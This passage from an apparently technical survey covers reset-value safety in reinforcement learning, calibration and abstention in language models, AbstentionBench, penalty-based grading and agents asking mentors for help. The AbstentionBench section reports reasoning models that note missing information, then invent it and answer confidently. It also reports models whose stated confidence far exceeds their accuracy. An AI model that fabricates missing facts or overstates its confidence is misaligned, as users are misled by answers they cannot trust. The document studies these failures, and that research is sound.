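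*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) tries to bring the value closer to the definition of a dead end. It first trains the recovery policy, separately from the task, to minimize future harm. The safety estimate then approximates the best achievable recovery, so the agent has to avoid only states from which even that recovery would fail.

*Leave no Trace* factors in uncertainty by estimating Q_reset with an ensemble. Eysenbach and colleagues compared three ways to combine the estimates. A pessimistic agent aborts if any estimate is below the threshold, a realist agent if the mean is below it, and an optimistic agent only if all the estimates are. With a threshold of 10 and estimates of 8, 15 and 40, only the pessimistic agent would abort.

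The choice mattered on the grid, where the pessimistic and realist agents stopped exploring when thresholds were high and never solved the task. It made little difference to the number of hard resets or the final reward in the continuous-control tests, which included the puck and the cliffs, perhaps because the networks' estimates seldom fell on both sides of the threshold at once.

An ensemble was still important. On the puck task, an agent with a single network failed to learn and needed many hard resets. The researchers suspect that an ensemble helps mainly because its estimates are less biased in unfamiliar states, and that the rule for handling disagreement contributes little. Kenton and colleagues' grid agents benefited in the same way from averaging nine networks, without using the spread of their estimates.

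An irreversible state can also be harmless. In one of the grids, two goals were equally good but the agent could never leave one of them. The reset policy blocked that goal, although nothing bad happened there. The method could also miss harm when the agent can still return to its starting position. A robot that bumps into someone and then goes back to where it started would have a high reset value throughout. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method counts every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach, and suggest assigning a separate penalty to each kind. A designer would then have to specify which outcomes are harmful, as Fatemi and colleagues did when they gave death a reward of −1.

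## Calibration and abstention in language models

Once a designer has quantified each harm, a system can weigh that harm against its own confidence. Researchers have studied this step closely in language models, because a grader can often mark their answers right or wrong. *Abstention* means declining to act or answer, or asking for help, because confidence is too low for the stakes.

Suppose a system is right with probability p, and abstaining is worth 0. Acting is then worth p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm on average, so the system should act only if

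p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

If an action brings a benefit of 1 with probability p = 0.95 and otherwise causes harm, its expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 when the harm is 1, and 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 when the harm is 100. The same confidence therefore justifies acting only in the first case. Acting is worthwhile when p exceeds harm/(benefit + harm), which is 0.5 for a harm of 1 and about 0.99 for a harm of 100.

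When a system can ask an expert instead of answering, the expert's errors matter too, as the backup policies' errors did in driving. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review a rule for this case in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The system should defer if its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. For example, a system that errs in 5% of cases, with a harm of 100 per error, loses 5 on average. An expert who errs in 2% of the same cases loses 2, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.

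### Calibrated but uninformative

The cost rule needs a calibrated p, but a calibrated p can still be uninformative, as it was in the forecast that gave every state the same 2% chance of danger.

An *error-coverage curve*, also called a risk-coverage curve, reveals this problem. It plots the error rate among attempted cases against the share of cases attempted, with the most confident cases attempted first. The table compares three invented models that would each get 80 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns 0, so under the cost rule a model should answer when its confidence is above 0.75.

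| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Error when attempting 80% | Points under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | Yes | 20% | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| 0.9 on 80 questions, 0.4 on 20 | Yes | 10% | 72 − 24 = 48 |
| 0.45 on the same 80, 0.2 on the same 20 | No | 10% | 0 |

The last two models have identical curves because halving every confidence doesn't change their order. But the third model's confidence never reaches 0.75, so it declines every question. An engineer who could test many thresholds would find one that works for this model, but calculating the threshold from the costs requires calibrated confidences.

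The curve weights all errors equally, so a model that declines trivial questions and gets dangerous ones wrong may have an excellent curve. Lin and colleagues point out that the curve also doesn't account for the consequences of an agent stopping partway through a task, when some of its actions may be irreversible.

### AbstentionBench

Some questions have no answer that a model could responsibly give. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such problems. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. It comes from Meta's research group FAIR, and its code is public.

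The researchers reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17 and built three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The questions cover six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even if it answers part of the question.

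A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample, but *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain and tests them on the benchmark, reports 82.3%. At either level of agreement, small differences between models' scores mean little.

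The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from, and found an average drop of 24%. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, but a further test supports it. When one of the reasoning models was allowed more reasoning before it had to answer, its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed level or fell. (Results for o1 were mixed.)

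More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining. They abstained better on grade-school math problems with missing context, but they abstained less on questions about recent events.

The reasoning models often wrote that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Information about solvability can be present in a model without controlling its output, as with the unused features that probes find in game-playing agents.

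AbstentionBench measures whether models abstain when a question can't be answered, not whether they recognize danger. It counts one missed abstention whether a model gives a wrong dose that could kill a dog or a wrong answer to an incomplete algebra problem that harms nobody.

### Newer models, same gap

The models in the original benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. Tests from 2026 use different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare with the original ones, but they support the same conclusion.

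*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the ordinary and reasoning versions of six open models. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, and wrote at length on questions they should have declined. As the title says, rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention.

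Abstention is also rare when models control robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% of cases where it could refer to several objects. Setting GPT 5.4 to reason more made it abstain less. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 on questions about images and documents, alone and in teams. No configuration closed even half the gap to human experts, although the paper estimated the experts' score instead of measuring it. Developers have since released stronger models than these.

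A separate check can help when a model doesn't abstain on its own. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) paired a model that solved tax problems with a second query that checked only whether the facts contradicted each other. If they did, the system abstained regardless of the solver's answer. With this check, the system abstained on 70–83% of the contradictory problems, and its accuracy on sound ones fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

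### Tests that reward guessing

If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading explains why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Developers optimize models for test scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

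Their remedy is to change the scoring of existing benchmarks and state the penalty in each question's instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) This is the cost rule in reverse, since it starts from the desired threshold and finds the harm that justifies it.

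Guessing is provably the best strategy under such grading, but this does not show that grading caused any particular model's behavior. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence of a causal link. They tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But that stage also used its own selection of mathematics and instruction-following tasks, so the reward may not be the only cause.

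Grading is only part of the explanation, since Kalai and colleagues show that errors start earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any test-oriented training.

They acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A model trained this way would learn to follow a stated penalty, but not to work out how harmful a mistake would be.

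### Raising the penalty

Telling existing models the penalty for a wrong answer has little effect on whether they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models the same questions with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct, but their willingness to answer hardly changed either, when it should have fallen. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

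This result challenges the proposed remedy but doesn't refute it. Kalai and colleagues want developers to optimize models for tests with penalties, and the models in this experiment were probably trained mostly under the old incentives.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

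All ten models still scored below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question. Their stated confidence was far too high on this test. For Gemini 3 Flash it averaged 89%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 50 percentage points. The cost rule can't make up for an error that large in p.

A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four ordinary models and two sets of questions, the AUC of verbal ratings was typically 0.13 higher for predicting the later decision than for predicting whether the answer was right. The typical difference was only 0.02 for confidence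 calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options.

Kumaran then removed the part of the verbal ratings that those probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain but barely predicted correctness. In one model, shifting the activations in a direction associated with verbal confidence also changed how often it abstained, so the link is more than a correlation.

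Kumaran compared different questions at the same stakes, while Wang and colleagues varied the stakes on the same questions. Their findings about whether confidence affects decisions can therefore both be true, though they seem to conflict. A model can abstain on the questions where its confidence is lowest and still not become more cautious when the stakes rise.

### Unsure or harmful

The rule for when to abstain uses both the probability of being wrong and the harm that would follow, but a confidence score estimates only the probability. A model should decline to give a recipe for a poison even if it is 99% sure the recipe is correct, and it can guess at a crossword answer without doing harm.

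Research tends to treat abstention due to uncertainty separately from abstention for safety. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish their subject from refusals based on safety policy or copyright. *Solving versus Verifying* mentions a 2025 healthcare review that also separates the two, but the review's framework for evaluating them is conceptual.

The experiment with rising penalties comes closer to testing whether a model recognizes harm, because it changes the harm while the question stays the same. But the prompt gave the harm as a number. An experimenter would have to change the situation instead, for example by asking for the same calculation once for a paint mixture and once for a child's medicine. A model that recognizes harm should require more confidence before answering about the medicine, without being told to.

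### Confidence over many steps

A language-model agent carrying out a long task needs to know at each step how likely the task is to succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state this probability with every action. If success earns a reward of 1 and later rewards aren't discounted, the correct probability equals the value function V, so this work directly connects language-model confidence to reinforcement learning.

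The training reward for a stated confidence c is

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honest estimates earn the most. If the true chance of success is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70.

Hathidara trained a small open model on recordings from three text environments: household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. After training, the AUC for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones was between 0.68 and 0.85, up from near chance.

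| Predictor of success | Household | Adventure | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with those two factors removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In the third row, a formula based only on how far the attempt had gone and how much the agent had written beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts often run longer, so a value function can score well on this test partly by tracking how late the step is. The last row shows that the agent had also learned something beyond these two measures.

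In a live version of the household tasks, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement in early warnings came from recognizing at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. Similarly, in robotics research, a signal scored well mainly by identifying tasks with few demonstrations.

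In the same study, the entropy of the agent's word choices before training predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. Training made the agent much more decisive, and low entropy then predicted success with an AUC of 0.399 in the text adventures and 0.430 in shopping. Both values are below chance (0.5), so the agent was somewhat more decisive in attempts that failed.

Multiplying the confidence in each step doesn't reliably give the confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, but never if one needs heads and the other tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, yet multiplying gives 0.25, which is wrong for both.

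*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the record of the whole attempt instead of the last action alone. Lin and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately at several points in a task. In their tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, averaging over all points hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number did.

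### A theory of asking for help

All these results depend on particular models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask what any agent could guarantee if one mistake can be irreparable. At each step t, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it altogether is

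μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Each step in a long run must therefore be extremely safe. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step gets through 1,000 steps without one only 37% of the time. Standard learning theory requires only that the *average* loss per step shrink toward zero, which still allows a catastrophe.

The first theorem shows that if the right action can vary without any learnable pattern, an agent that asks its mentor for advice less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, so that advice in one reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask in all of them, so it has to guess in some.

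The positive result assumes that the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It also assumes *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's action in situation x is m(x), then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

With L = 1 and a distance of 0.05, borrowing the advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most five percentage points.

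The algorithm chooses a policy that fits the mentor's past answers. The agent queries the mentor if the current situation is too far from every stored situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. It also queries at random to learn which policies fit. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each one can do. As the planned run gets longer, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it queries approach zero.

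The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on that share over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million steps, that factor is 0.10 for n = 1 but 0.72 for n = 10, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. An actual agent might ask far less often than this worst-case bound allows.

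*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in a single run with no resets. The agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge because it can't learn from its own experience where an untried action leads, as with the cell that held either lava or treasure.

Local generalization is a strong assumption near a hazard. Two pictures of the corridor with lava on opposite sides may differ in only a few pixels, but the mentor's action in one is fatal in the other. Either L must be so large that the guarantee is worthless, or the distance measure must place the two pictures far apart. The 2025 paper discusses a similar case, in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumps once it is wider than 3 mm. A good encoding would therefore separate spots of 3 and 3.1 mm.

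The agent only needs to know how far the current situation is from earlier ones, not the encoding. But if that distance is computed from features that omit the lava, it will be zero when only the lava has moved, and the agent won't ask for help. The theory therefore assumes that the distance measure already reflects whatever makes a situation dangerous.

The agent asks its mentor for help because a situation is unfamiliar, not because it is harmful, and it never observes the probability of catastrophe. It can be almost as safe as its mentor without representing harm at all, just as a pessimistic offline agent avoids lava by keeping to what its recorded data covers.

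### From marked answers to predicted returns

Several of these tools work for value functions without much change. If an agent rejects some tasks, as the door-opening agents did, an engineer can draw an error-coverage curve by counting failures among the tasks it attempts. Hathidara's controls for step number and task difficulty apply to any value function scored against whole-episode outcomes. Where the value is a probability, as in Hathidara's tasks, an engineer can also check its calibration directly.

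Most value functions predict a return instead, which already includes the harm. An agent that receives 1 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise should learn a Q of −4.05. It can compare this with the value of abstaining and needs no separate threshold for p. But Q alone doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a guaranteed moderate loss. A language model's confidence, by contrast, is a probability that doesn't account for how bad an error would be.

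Ensemble disagreement can't take the place of p in the cost rule, because it isn't a probability of harm.

The largest difference is in how to check the estimate. The answer to a factual question is right or wrong whatever the model does next, but the correct value of a state depends on how the agent acts afterwards. A ledge beside lava may be worth 0.9 to an agent that jumps well and −0.5 to one that jumps badly. If training improves the agent's jumping, a previously correct estimate becomes wrong even though the state is the same.

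Outcomes recorded under one policy are therefore the wrong standard for judging estimates about another. The same problem arises when a warning works. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it has a 20% chance of succeeding alone, calls a person and succeeds with their help. The estimate looks too pessimistic when compared with that outcome. To check it fairly, the engineer would have to let the agent continue alone in some of these cases, which may be unacceptable when failure means a crash or a death.

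Some value functions estimate the best achievable return, such as the lowest possible risk of death in the sepsis study. No single outcome can confirm or refute such an estimate, because a patient's death doesn't show whether a better sequence of treatments existed.
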